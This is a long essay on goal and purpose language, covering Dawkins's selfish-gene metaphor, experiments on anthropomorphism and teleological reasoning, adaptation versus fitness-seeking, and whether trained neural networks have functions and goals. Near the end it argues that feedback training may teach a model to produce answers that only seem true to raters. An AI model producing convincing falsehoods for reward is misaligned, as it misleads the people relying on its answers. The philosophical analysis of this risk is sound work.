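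Midgley conceded in 1983 that Dawkins had explained determinism well in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). She still worried about fatalism, the idea that effort is useless because something else is in control. Dawkins had called people "robot vehicles blindly programmed to preserve the selfish molecules known as genes", and in 1981 he said that this was literally true, not a metaphor, provided that one defined certain key words as biologists do. Midgley answered that he had defined "gene" and "selfish" but not "machine", "vehicle" or "blindly programmed", the words that suggested helplessness. He could have restated the sentence without them as the true but much less astonishing claim that human bodies have features that helped genes to survive.

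### The book at fifty

Oxford University Press published a 50th-anniversary edition of *The Selfish Gene* in June 2026, with a new epilogue and appendix. According to Prospect's *Dawkins's leap of faith*, the appendix contains notes that Dawkins's father took as a schoolboy in 1932, when his teacher thought aloud about heredity in terms much like the gene's-eye view. Dawkins first saw the notes in 1985.

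In the epilogue to *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins considers how the study of genes has changed since 1976, when the human genome had not been sequenced and the word "genomics" did not exist. He says his book is about genetics, the study of how inherited traits pass down the generations, rather than genomics, the study of what genes are. He thinks its message would hold on any planet with life, whatever the hereditary material.

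This makes it hard for new discoveries about DNA to refute the theory, as the old definition of "gene" already did. It also means the theory doesn't explain what a stretch of DNA does in a cell. Ball describes a resulting split between developmental biologists, who see a gene as a resource for building and maintaining an organism, and evolutionary biologists, who see it as something like a small agent with strategies for its own persistence. Brown concludes that everything in the book is true as long as one understands that neither "selfish" nor "gene" has its usual meaning.

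Reviewers differed in which of the three disputes they emphasized. Ball was mainly concerned with the metaphor. The historian of science Nathaniel Comfort wrote in *Nature* that the book had seemed harmless when he first read it, but that its determinism and its passive picture of organisms now troubled him. He took it to imply that traits such as aggression are hard-wired. This conclusion does not follow from the definitions or Hamilton's rule, although a reader could easily get that impression from "blindly programmed".

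The Freethinker's reviewer, by contrast, thought the central argument was as relevant as ever and clearly explained kin altruism, including why sterile ants might help their queen. But the reviewer also wrote that genes build bodies as "automata in which they ride, do battle, and engineer their own proliferation". Unlike "selfish", the verbs "ride", "do battle" and "engineer" have no technical definition that readers could look up.

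## Evidence on how people read goal language

Dawkins defined "selfish" without reference to motives, but some readers still took his book to be about human character. A writer who says that a goal word is only a metaphor assumes that the metaphor won't affect what readers believe. Psychologists have tested parts of this assumption. Many of their experiments measure how readily people describe or explain things in terms of goals. Showing that wording misleads people requires changing the wording and measuring what they then believe, and fewer experiments do this.

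### Triangles with motives

In the best-known experiment, which is also one of the oldest, Heider and Simmel (1944, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*) showed 34 undergraduate women a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked the women only to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people, and even the exception, who kept almost entirely to geometry, called the large triangle "he" near the end. Nineteen of the women told a connected story, typically one in which two men fight over a girl.

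A second group of 36 was told to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar. This is evidence that viewers agreed closely about its character, but not that they saw a character unprompted, because the questions included "Why did the two triangles fight?" A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two again saw human actions, though their stories varied more.

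*Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* replicated the main result 75 years later with 32 new colour videos. Its 66 participants, like those in the original study, described the shapes in social terms without being told to.

These descriptions don't suggest that anyone believed a cardboard triangle could really get angry. One of the women wrote about lovers in a two-dimensional world and apologised for not having caught their exact conversation. Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chases" in their own summary of the film because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too hard to follow. The experiment is good evidence that people use goal words when they see certain kinds of movement, but it did not test whether those words lead them to false conclusions.

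### Why rocks are pointy

Explaining something by a purpose commits a person to more than describing it as if it had one. In *Why Are Rocks Pointy?* (1999), the developmental psychologist Deborah Kelemen asked adults and children from the first, second and fourth grades to explain properties of living and non-living things, such as why some prehistoric rocks were pointy. The physical answer was that bits of stuff had piled up over a long time. The purposive answers were that the points stopped animals from sitting on the rocks and smashing them, or that animals could scratch on them when they itched. Adults mostly reserved purposive explanations for living things, while the younger children preferred them for rocks too, even after hearing that adults explain such things physically.

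Frank Keil had earlier found that second-graders were more selective. As Kelemen (2003) recounts, he asked why a plant or an emerald was green, and the children chose the answer that gave a purpose more often for the plant. The two results can both be true, since children could favour purposes for plants and still accept them for rocks when the purposes offered sound sensible. The results do suggest that children's answers depend on the options they are given.

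Kelemen (2012) argues that many misunderstandings of evolution come from this early habit. That is plausible, and it would mean that much of the problem starts before people encounter biologists' metaphors.

### Scientists in a hurry

The most cited finding about experts comes from Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*. They asked 80 physical scientists at leading American universities to judge statements such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe", which is false on the selected-effect theory because trees did not come to release oxygen because it benefits animals. Scientists with no time limit accepted about 15% of the purposive statements, while those given 3.2 seconds per statement accepted about 29%. Accuracy on control statements was only 3 percentage points lower in the timed group. Kelemen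 and her colleagues concluded that people explain things by their purpose by default, and that scientific training suppresses this tendency but doesn't remove it.

Time pressure had the same effect on humanities scholars. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that they accepted no more of the statements than the scientists did, so any protection seems to come from education in general. When Rottman and colleagues (2017) repeated the test with adults in China, time pressure lowered accuracy by 14 points on purposive statements and 6 on controls.

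The interpretation is much weaker than the finding. Roberts, Handley and Polito (2022), in *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, pointed out that people in a hurry may simply accept more false statements of every kind. They recruited 273 English speakers online and separated the false control statements, such as "Houses have doorbells in order to make dogs bark", from the true ones. These are the shares that participants wrongly accepted:

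| Type of statement | No time limit | 3.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Unwarranted purpose in nature | 38% | 55% |
| Plainly false control | 5% | 14% |

Acceptance rose more for purposive statements than for false controls in percentage points. But almost nobody accepts the false controls without time pressure, so a small rise there is large relative to how much people normally vary. In standard deviations, the effect was 0.79 for purposive statements and 1.03 for false controls. The odds of acceptance doubled for purposive statements and roughly tripled for false controls. The pattern was the same in a second study of Australian undergraduates, 168 of whom passed the checks on accuracy and speed.

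Roberts and his colleagues also measured how long people took to answer without a time limit. If rejecting a purpose means overcoming an intuition, it should take longer than accepting one. Rejecting took 4.46 seconds on average and accepting took 4.35, a difference well within chance. They acknowledge a flaw in their method. Many more people failed the checks in the hurried group (62 of 162) than in the other (11 of 111), so the two groups were no longer quite alike. Earlier studies of this kind were open to the same problem.

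So scientists accept more bad explanations when hurried, but nobody has shown that they secretly believe in purposes. It is also unclear whether accepting a purpose-based explanation involves imagining a mind. Kelemen theorizes that we explain nature by purposes because we overextend the way we explain people's actions. In both 2022 studies, however, the correlation between accepting such explanations and a general tendency to anthropomorphize was just under 0.2, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation among people.

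### What wording does to learners

Teachers have long worried that goal language causes misconceptions about evolution. In *Changing Minds With the Story of Adaptation*, Emmons (2016) lists ambiguous or misleading textbook wording, along with religious objections, among the reasons students find adaptation hard. Legare, Lane and Evans (2013) tested the effect of wording most directly, in *Anthropomorphizing Science*. They gave children short narratives that described evolutionary change in terms of what animals wanted, what they needed, or natural selection. Children who heard the anthropomorphic version, about what animals wanted, were the least likely to reach a scientifically accurate interpretation. The other two versions had similar, positive effects.

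The result for "need" is surprising, since many biology teachers also object to that word. Legare and colleagues suggest that talk of needs can help children move toward the evolutionary explanation. One possible reason is that a need, unlike a want, does not supply a rival cause. "The birds wanted longer beaks" sounds like a complete explanation in which desire caused the change, while "The birds needed longer beaks" leaves open how they got them. If so, the harm comes from wording that suggests desire, and wording that suggests only function may be fairly safe. This is one experiment with children, though, and it would be worth repeating with older students before changing textbooks.

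Other classroom studies provide less evidence about wording than they seem to. Kelemen (2015) and her co-workers taught natural selection to children aged five to eight with a picture book that explained it step by step. The children learned a surprising amount, but they all heard the same kind of language, so the story, the pictures or the order of the steps could explain the success. In 2017 Elizabeth Barnes and colleagues found that undergraduates who reasoned more teleologically at the start of a course learned less about natural selection from it. Whether they accepted evolution made little difference to how much they learned. The study correlated learning with students' habits of thought and did not vary the wording of the course.

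A study by Wingert and colleagues (2022) comes closer to a remedy, testing an evolution course that directly challenged students' purposive explanations. Students ended the semester with fewer such explanations and a better understanding of selection than students in a comparison course. The 83 students had chosen their courses, however, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The course also demanded much more of students than reading a sentence that says "wants" is a metaphor. Researchers should have settled whether such a sentence helps by itself, but few have studied it.

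### A beast, a virus and a rising market

Experiments on public policy test more directly whether a metaphor changes what adults conclude. In "Metaphors We Think With" (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave students a report on crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics. In the first experiment, with 485 students, about 74% of those who read "beast" proposed more policing and punishment, compared with 56% of those who read "virus". Only 3% named the metaphor as an influence on their answer, while most cited the statistics. If this is right, readers can't correct for a metaphor just by knowing that it is one, because they don't notice its effect on them.

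The finding that metaphors for crime shift people's policy opinions may not hold. Gerard Steen and colleagues ran four follow-up experiments in 2014, adding a version with no metaphor, and found no difference between the versions. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement regardless of the wording. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first study, and that they again found an effect with updated measures. Together, these results suggest that a single metaphor can shift opinions under some conditions, but that the effect is small enough to disappear when the materials change slightly.

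In "Metaphors and the Market" (2007), Michael Morris and colleagues compared ways of reporting share prices. Agent metaphors describe a price as doing something, as when an index "climbs", while object metaphors describe it as being moved, as when it "is swept upward". People who read agent metaphors were more likely to expect the trend to continue. A verb can thus affect what readers expect a process to do next even if they would deny that the process has intentions. Saying "it's only a metaphor" addresses the literal claim but not that expectation.

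Metaphors can also change how serious a risk seems. Stephen Flusberg and colleagues reported in 2017 that Americans who read about a "war" on climate change saw climate change as more urgent and risky than did those who read about a "race". This might be good or bad, depending on how large the risk is.

### Machines, tools and companions

Readers can't rely on common knowledge that AI has no mind, the way they can with triangles and share prices. In "Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them", Allison Chen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. They then asked to what extent such models have mental capacities, including intentions and memory. The companion group attributed more of these capacities to the models than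 the other groups did. The result held in a second study with 604 people.

This is the best evidence that a portrayal of AI affects what kind of mind people attribute to it, and the replication strengthens it. But a video about companionship differs from one about machinery in much more than its verbs. Nanna Inie and colleagues (2024) changed only the descriptions of two invented AI products, and their 954 participants did not trust the anthropomorphic versions more overall. The two results are compatible, because trusting a product is different from believing it has intentions.

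Ziv Epstein and colleagues showed in 2020 that calling an image-making system an agent instead of a tool changed how people divided credit and responsibility between the system and the humans around it. For a sentence such as "the model wants reward", the interesting outcome would be what people expect the model to do in a situation unlike its training, which none of these experiments measured.

### Whether anyone can do without it

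Some writers think the search for neutral wording is hopeless. *Evolution Isn't Teleological, Writing About it Is* argues that subject-object grammar and stories that connect events through agents suggest intention even in arguments against teleology. McGellin, Grand and Sullivan (2021), in *Stop avoiding the inevitable*, likewise treat anthropomorphism as a basic part of human psychology and language. Varella (2018), in *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology*, adds that goal language helps biologists find new questions and explain things briefly, and that banning it can backfire.

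The claim about grammar seems right. "Selection removed the pale moths" has a subject that does something, and prose that always avoids such wording soon becomes unreadable. But that doesn't make all such wording equally risky. "Removed" suggests much less intent than "wanted to be rid of". The evidence that goal wording *helps* learners is thin. Varella offers a review and proposes teaching strategies that still need testing, and the clearest experimental support is the result for "need", a mild example of goal wording.

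Novices and experts probably understand the same goal language differently. Science-Education-Research's *Anthropomorphism in public science discourse* argues that such language may be a figure of speech when a science writer uses it and a sign of a real misconception when a student does. An expert who reads that a gene "wants" copies already knows the causal explanation and can substitute it for the verb, but a student may not know it.

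That is a reason to expect experts to be misled less often, but it is not direct evidence that they are. The scientists tested under time pressure were physical scientists judging other people's sentences, and most of the sentences were far from their own research. None of the experiments described here bears on Godfrey-Smith's worry about "Darwinian paranoia" among evolutionary biologists. They also don't test whether the word "cheat" kept microbiologists from seeing how mats of bacteria reproduce, or whether the word "reward" leads machine-learning researchers to expect trained models to seek it.

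Such tests would not be hard to design. One could give microbiologists the same data on bacteria that form mats by making glue, calling the cells that make none "cheats" in half the copies and "non-producers" in the rest, and count how many in each group suggest that these cells might start the next mat. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that goal words mislead working scientists rests on case histories, which can't show what the same scientists would have thought with different words.

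## What organisms want and what their traits were selected for

In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) accused many of their colleagues in evolutionary research on human behaviour of mistaking evolution's supposed goal for a goal that people have. By their account, these researchers reasoned that because selection favours traits that spread genes, people must in some sense be striving to spread theirs. Tooby and Cosmides suspected that phrases such as "fitness striving" caused the mistake. They noted that physicists say a muon "wants to decay", which is harmless until someone takes it literally. They did not test whether the wording was the cause, but the reasoning is faulty either way.

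### Two explanations of one migration

Mayr (1961), in *Cause and Effect in Biology*, asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire flew south on a particular night in August. The proximate causes, which act on the bird during its own life, were that the days had grown short enough to make it ready to migrate and that a cold front had just arrived. The ultimate causes were that warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so ancestors that left in time had more descendants than those that stayed. The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology* quotes Mayr's description of ultimate causes as "causes that have a history".

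Scientific American's *The New Meanings of How and Why in Biology?* describes proximate causes as answers to "how" questions and ultimate causes as answers to "why" questions. Those labels are useful but can mislead when desires are involved. If someone opened the fridge because she wanted something sweet, her desire answers a "why" question, but it is a proximate cause. A selected-effect function belongs to the ultimate explanation. A young warbler on its first migration has never experienced winter, so starvation can explain why warblers migrate without this warbler fearing it.

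### Executing adaptations

In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) argued, much as Tooby and Cosmides had, that selection built many specific mechanisms into people and that "fitness maximizing" is not among them. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes a later slogan of Tooby and Cosmides: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An organism executes an adaptation when an inherited mechanism responds in its usual way, regardless of the response's current effects. It would be pursuing fitness if it represented its own reproductive success and chose actions for their expected effect on that success.

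Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a cleaner fish that usually begins life as a female and becomes male when it is the largest fish in its group. The change tends to bring more offspring, because a large male can fertilize the eggs of several females. But the inherited rule depends only on size, so the largest female would presumably still change sex in an aquarium where no young could survive.

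Symons goes further and says that a general rule such as "maximize your offspring" could not guide behaviour at all, any more than the single instruction "win" could guide a chess program. AlphaZero weakens the comparison, because it learned to play well with winning as its only measure of success. But it played millions of games, each with a clear result. An animal has one life, and most of the evidence about how many descendants it will leave arrives after its death. Nor can a ground squirrel observe anything from which it could learn to value a sibling's survival half as much as its own.

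This is a good argument against a mind that starts with fitness as its goal and must learn everything else, but it does not rule out a mind with many specialized abilities and fitness as its overall aim. Someone who has read Hamilton could adopt that aim. We therefore need evidence to determine whether any organism has it.

### A taste for sugar

For our fruit-eating ancestors, sweetness was a sign of ripe fruit and therefore of energy. Those who sought out sweet food got more energy when food was scarce, and left more descendants. Cats, by contrast, are descended from meat-eaters and are indifferent to sugar because the gene for one part of their sweet receptor no longer works.

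The human mechanism begins with receptors on the tongue, whose signals reach parts of the brain involved in pleasure and motivation. Saccharin tastes sweet because these receptors respond to a molecule's shape rather than the energy in it. Something other than taste also responds to sugar itself. Ivan de Araujo and colleagues reported in 2008 that mice with no working sense of sweetness still came to prefer sugar water to plain water, but developed no such preference for sucralose, an artificial sweetener.

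A person wants something sweet, or a particular cake. She may not be thinking about energy, and if she is, she may want to avoid it. Someone who drinks diet cola to stay slim wants the sweetness without the energy intake that made a taste for sweetness spread.

Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, describes taste buds as adapted to conditions that included near-starvation but now operating where chocolate is cheap. Taste does adjust somewhat. In 1971 Michel Cabanac reported that people found sweet solutions less pleasant after drinking glucose. But the effect wears off, and many people with plenty of food still eat more sugar than is good for them. LessWrong Wiki suggests that if taste did track fitness, people with too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

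Some tastes change with what the body needs. Curt Richter showed in the 1930s that rats without adrenal glands, which lose dangerous amounts of salt, drink much more salt water and so survive. Rats have a mechanism that responds to a shortage of salt. If they pursued fitness in general, they would also make up for other shortages, including those for which no special mechanism had evolved.

Symons points out that the taste for sugar is an adaptation whether or not it is adaptive today. The taste may not reduce fitness much, since the diseases that sugar promotes mostly kill people after they have had children. Diet cola, which is sweet but contains no sugar, is therefore better evidence than diabetes about what people want.

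### When behaviour tracks fitness

Some researchers took the opposite view because behaviour often fits what fitness would require. Dung flies, for example, copulate for nearly the best possible time, and anthropologists looked for similar cases in humans. Napoleon Chagnon reported in 1988 that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children on average than other men of similar age. In the same year, John and Stamati Crook concluded that marriages in which several husbands share a wife had promoted fitness under some Tibetan conditions. Symons quotes the Crooks as saying that the central Darwinian prediction is that people are "endeavouring consciously or unconsciously to optimize their reproductive success".

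Tooby and Cosmides reply that a match between behaviour and fitness needs explaining, and that fitness itself can't explain it. Mechanisms that evolved under similar conditions would produce the match without anyone trying to increase their fitness. A Yanomamö man might kill for revenge, safety or status among other men, and have more children as a result. Symons adds that people who step out of the way of trucks presumably leave more descendants than people who don't, but nobody would count children to study how people detect trucks.

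Both views predict behaviour that promotes fitness when conditions resemble those in which the mechanisms evolved, but their predictions differ in new conditions. Symons cites a study from the 1980s of the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, with severe effects on their health. Some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back, for a 12-hour supply. Heavy smokers gave up chances to earn food and goods, and men with fewer goods were less likely to obtain wives. We would expect this if the drugs acted on existing mechanisms of pleasure and craving. Someone who thinks that the Efe were pursuing fitness has to find a hidden benefit or suppose that they misjudged the harm.

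The growth of the human population does not show that people pursue fitness either. Tooby and Cosmides accept that people have, on average, reproduced very successfully, since the population grew from five million to five billion in 10,000 years. But they attribute most or all of this growth to better food production and public health. A few very successful kinds of behaviour could produce such growth even if many others had no effect on reproduction or reduced it.

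### What contraception shows

Harmful behaviour alone doesn't show that an organism lacks an aim. A hedgehog that rolls into a ball in front of a car may want to survive but misunderstand cars. Contraception is better evidence of a missing aim because people use it knowing what it does. As Symons says, most people in industrial societies choose to have far fewer children than they know they could have. They know this because they can see couples of ordinary means with very large families.

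In 2012, Anna Goodman and colleagues studied records of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, and of their descendants. Smaller families went with better school results and higher incomes for the descendants, but with fewer descendants in the long run. This counts against the argument that people pursue fitness by having small families as a long-term investment. That argument relies on the fact that parents with two children can spend more on each, much as a bird that lays too many eggs may raise fewer chicks. The result also counts against the idea that people maximize their fitness unconsciously, because an unconscious strategy should still have produced more descendants.

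Contraception is strong evidence that most people do not want as many descendants as possible above everything else. But many couples use it to choose when to have children, so it isn't evidence that they don't want any. In a survey of Michigan adults that Jennifer and Zachary Neal published in 2022, a substantial minority, about 22%, neither had children nor wanted them.

Parents limited their families long before the pill, sometimes by infanticide, so contraception also doesn't show that people once pursued fitness and then stopped. Paul Bugos and Lorraine McCarthy recorded 54 infanticides among 141 births to a group of Ayoreo women in Bolivia. Such choices could have raised or lowered the number of surviving children, depending on the circumstances. But they do show that a desire for sex was never enough to keep a child alive, since an infant dies unless somebody wants to look after it.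 Contraception separated sex from conception but left the desire to care for children in place.

### The missing premise

The faulty inference from selection to desire has this form, where F is some effect such as getting energy or leaving descendants:

1. Selection favoured traits because they promoted F.
2. Selection produced this mind.
3. Therefore, this mind wants F.

Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. The dieter with her cola is an example if F is getting energy. The argument also needs the premise that some of the variants available to selection represented F as an outcome to bring about, and that selection favoured them over variants that promoted F in other ways. People make the same inference about trained models, where it needs a similar premise.

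When F is fitness, such variants were probably never available. Our ancestors had no concept of a gene and could not have learned from experience how their actions affected the number of gene copies several generations later, so a mutation would have had to supply much of that understanding.

Even when a representation is available, selection may not favour using it. Suppose that 95% of the sweet things a forager finds are nourishing and provide 10 units each, while the rest are poisonous and take away 10. A forager that eats everything sweet gains an average of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 units per item. Another forager works out the real effect of each item and never eats a bad one, which brings in an average of 9.5 units, but the extra time and brain tissue use up 1 unit per item. It is left with 8.5, so selection favours the simple taste for sweetness.

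If only 60% of sweet things were nourishing, the simple taste would yield 2 units and the careful judgement would yield 5. Selection would then favour judgement, if that variant existed.

### Animals that want food and people who want heirs

The missing premise is much more plausible for food. An animal can perceive food, eating it has effects within minutes, and the best way to get it keeps changing. An animal that represents food as a goal can use a method none of its ancestors used.

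Okasha describes a test by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness. If the rat presses as much as before, the pressing is a habit. If it presses less, its behaviour depends on whether it currently wants the food. Dickinson also requires the animal to learn which of its actions causes the food to appear, which Okasha finds too strict. Dickinson argues that rats meet both conditions.

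Okasha thinks some other animals probably have desires too. Western scrub jays delay hiding food while other birds are watching. Piping plovers pretend to have a broken wing, which draws predators away from their chicks. They adjust the display closely to the predator's position and movement. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau argues that the plover wants to lead the intruder away. If she is right, the plover wants something close to what selection favoured, though protecting chicks is not the same as maximizing fitness.

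It can be hard to say exactly what an animal wants. A reed warbler will keep feeding a cuckoo chick that has grown much bigger than she is. Perhaps she wants to feed whatever begs in her nest, or perhaps she wants to feed her own young and mistakes the cuckoo for one of them. We can't tell which from the fact that selection favoured feeding one's own young.

People can tell us what they want, and some cultures value descendants very highly. In Genesis, God promises Abraham offspring as numerous as the stars. The Chinese philosopher Mencius called having no heir the worst failure of a child's duty to parents. Among the Hutterites, a religious community in North America that rejected birth control, women who had finished having children by 1950 had typically borne more than ten. It is nearly true to say that people in these cultures want many descendants. But religion and custom do much to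 explain why they want so many more than their neighbours do, and the Hutterites' genes did not need to contain a representation of fitness.

Even people who want descendants may not specifically want genetic ones. In China and ancient Rome, families without a son could adopt one to carry on the family name and rites. A Roman who adopted an unrelated man got the heir he wanted, but the adoption did not pass on his genes.

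## What trained networks and their parts are for

A heart's function is to pump blood, whatever its owner wants. Some philosophers argue that training gives functions to the parts of a neural network much as natural selection gave the heart its function, although a network has no ancestors and leaves no offspring.

### Parts that last because of what they do

On the selected-effect theory, a heart's function is to pump because the pumping of earlier hearts helps explain why hearts exist today. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) similarly argues that an arrangement of parameters gets its function from what it did to lower the loss, because training keeps arrangements that reduce error.

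But some parameters keep their values through training without doing anything. Suppose a model multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the results. In every training example, the first input is 1, the second is 0 and the correct output is 1. Gradient descent on the squared error brings w₁ to 1 because other values produce errors. If w₂ starts at 0.7, it stays there because it has no effect on the loss, so only w₁ keeps its value because of what it does.

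Engineers often add weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If it removes 1% per step and the learning rate is 0.1, w₁ settles at about 0.95, where gradient descent raises it as fast as the decay lowers it, while w₂ falls below 0.005 within 500 steps. With weight decay, a parameter stays large only if it keeps reducing the error, much as working hearts remain common only because selection keeps removing harmful mutations.

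Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 plus 5 is 2. The network first memorized the training examples and did badly on new ones. It then developed a general method of placing the numbers on a circle and adding by moving around it, and afterwards lost the parts that stored the memorized answers. It is natural to say that the surviving parts are for adding.

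A critic can reply that training selected nothing here, since gradient descent adjusts one set of parameters and does not sort a population. Garson, who extended the theory to things that persist without being copied, still requires a population whose members use a shared resource. One could say that the parts of a network compete for error to correct, and that once the general method gives the right answers, too little error remains to keep the memorized answers from decaying. That argument is ingenious but strained, because a network doesn't divide into definite members as a group of mice does.

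A better answer is that functions don't require a population. The philosopher Nicholas Shea treats natural selection and learning from feedback as two separate ways for a feature to acquire a function. Both can stabilize a feature because of its effects, and both build complex systems that bring about outcomes reliably. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) applies this account to trained networks. Shea's inclusion of learning is principled because it keeps what made selected-effect functions useful. A part's training history helps explain why the part is there and sets a standard by which it can fail.

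Goldstein and Levinstein consider a different objection, that mutations are random whereas gradient descent changes parameters in the direction of lower loss. They reply that this doesn't matter, and they seem right, since on this theory a thing's function depends on why it persists, not on how it first arose. But they also claim that in both cases optimization "creates a clear sense of a goal", and their argument for functions doesn't depend on that claim.

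### Butlin's distinction between functions and goals

Butlin also asks which machine-learning systems are agents, in a minimal sense that doesn't require plans or reflection. He starts from criteria that the American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed. For Dretske, a system's output is an action if

- the system has internal states that correlate with some feature of its environment,
- the system learns to produce the output when it is in such a state, and
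- it learns this partly because of the correlation.

When a bird learns to eat red pellets, its visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view. Because pecking in that state brings food, the state comes to cause pecking. The requirement of learning excludes thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer.

AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, meets all three conditions. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and supervised training connected that pattern to the output "panda" because of the correlation. DQN, a system from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning, also meets the conditions. Butlin concludes that Dretske's criteria are too generous. AlexNet has the function of classifying images but, like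 a heart, does not pursue a goal.

On his account, the two systems differ in whether they learn from the consequences of their outputs. After AlexNet labels a picture, the training program supplies the correct label, and the output has no effect on which picture comes next. Each move DQN makes affects what appears on the screen next, and the only feedback is a change in the score. A move that scores nothing may be the only way to reach a position where high scores are possible.

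DQN handles this with a method called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, the program changes that estimate by a fraction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and a′ is the action that currently looks best there. The discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less.

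Suppose that turning left in a game earns 1 point and ends it, while turning right earns nothing but leads to a room with a button worth 10 points. Every estimate starts at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update closes half the gap. The first time the system turns right, the estimate for turning right stays at 0, but pressing the button raises the button's estimate to 5. The second time, the gap for turning right is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate for turning right rises to 2.25. The estimate for turning left can never exceed 1. From then on, the system prefers to turn right because doing so leads to the button.

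Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental and defines agency by it. On his view, a system is an agent if and only if it produces some outputs selectively, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to their instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and its function must be to promote some kind of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes. He holds that all agents, and only agents, have goals in this sense. Although parts can have functions, only whole systems have goals, because they produce the sequences of outputs that lead to reward.

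The distinction doesn't exactly match the one between supervised and reinforcement learning. A program that repeatedly chooses among slot machines is generally not an agent, because its choice doesn't change the situation it faces next. So the one-parameter model that chose between actions A and B had no goal in Butlin's sense, even though it was trained with reward. A system that did acquire a goal keeps it after training ends, because the goal depends on the system's history.

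Engineers could record DQN's move in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to make the same moves. The two might play identically, yet Butlin's reliance on history leads him to the odd conclusion that only DQN is an agent. He is consistent, since he also accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. But on his view, someone who already knows how both networks are disposed to move can't predict anything more from the fact that one of them has a goal.

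Butlin says he is not describing what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or how goal-directed behaviour in animals differs from habit. A rat that presses a lever purely from habit could therefore have a goal in his sense.

### Predicting words and earning rewards

While a language model learns to predict text, its outputs never affect its inputs. If the text is "The cat sat on the mat" and the model gives a high probability to "sofa", the next input still contains "mat". The model therefore cannot learn to choose words for their effect on later inputs. Butlin concludes that such a model is not an agent. When people use the model to write, each new word becomes part of the next input, but this never happened during training.

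Butlin mentions InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further by reinforcement learning, but does not say whether it is an agent. Under his test, the answer depends on what counts as one output. If the output is a whole reply, and each prompt is unrelated to the last, the model is like the program that plays slot machines. If the output is a single word, each word affects the next input, and the reward depends on the whole sequence. A phrase like "let me check" might receive no reward by itself, but training will make it more likely if replies containing it tend to score well.

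The second description is closer to how the network works, because the network runs again for each word, with its earlier words as input. The ambiguity matters less for models trained on longer tasks, where the model runs a command, reads the result and chooses another. Even if each command counts as one output, its effects change the next input. These models have goals on Butlin's account.

### What a network's internal states represent

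Philosophers have also used the functions that a network's internal states acquire in training to say what those states are about, as Millikan and Neander did for the frog. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers trained a separate program to read the state of each of the 64 squares from the model's internal activity, and the program's error rate was only 1.7%. When they edited that activity as if a square had changed, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

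This shows that the internal states carry information about the board and that the model uses it. The history of training provides a standard for judging whether those states are correct. If tracking the board lowered the loss, and training preserved the states for that reason, then their function is to track the board. When the state that normally goes with a black piece occurs but the piece is white, the model has misrepresented the board.

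In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a model that has only received text can represent anything beyond text. They argue that a representation must carry information about something in the world, and that a history of learning or selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think a language model can meet the first requirement indirectly, because people who deal with the world wrote the text. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it.

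The second requirement is harder to meet. Success at predicting the next word depends on what the text contains, so training on this task does not obviously give a model any function that concerns the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that later training on human feedback can give it one. If people rank truthful answers above false ones, the model's success depends partly on how the world is, and the model acquires the function of producing true statements. A false answer is then a failure to perform that function, however often the model gives one. They suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in a narrow domain such as Othello. In a 2026 blog post with the same title, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that having states with content does not imply having a mind, and that the content may not match any human concept.

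Their argument depends on what the ratings track. People reward answers they believe to be true, so they rate convincing falsehoods highly and may rate unwelcome truths poorly. In Sober's terms, there may be selection for convincing answers and only selection of true ones. The argument works if raters check the facts, because truth is then part of what causes the reward. If they rely on their impressions, the model may only acquire the function of producing answers that seem true to people like them.

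### Functions from people's purposes

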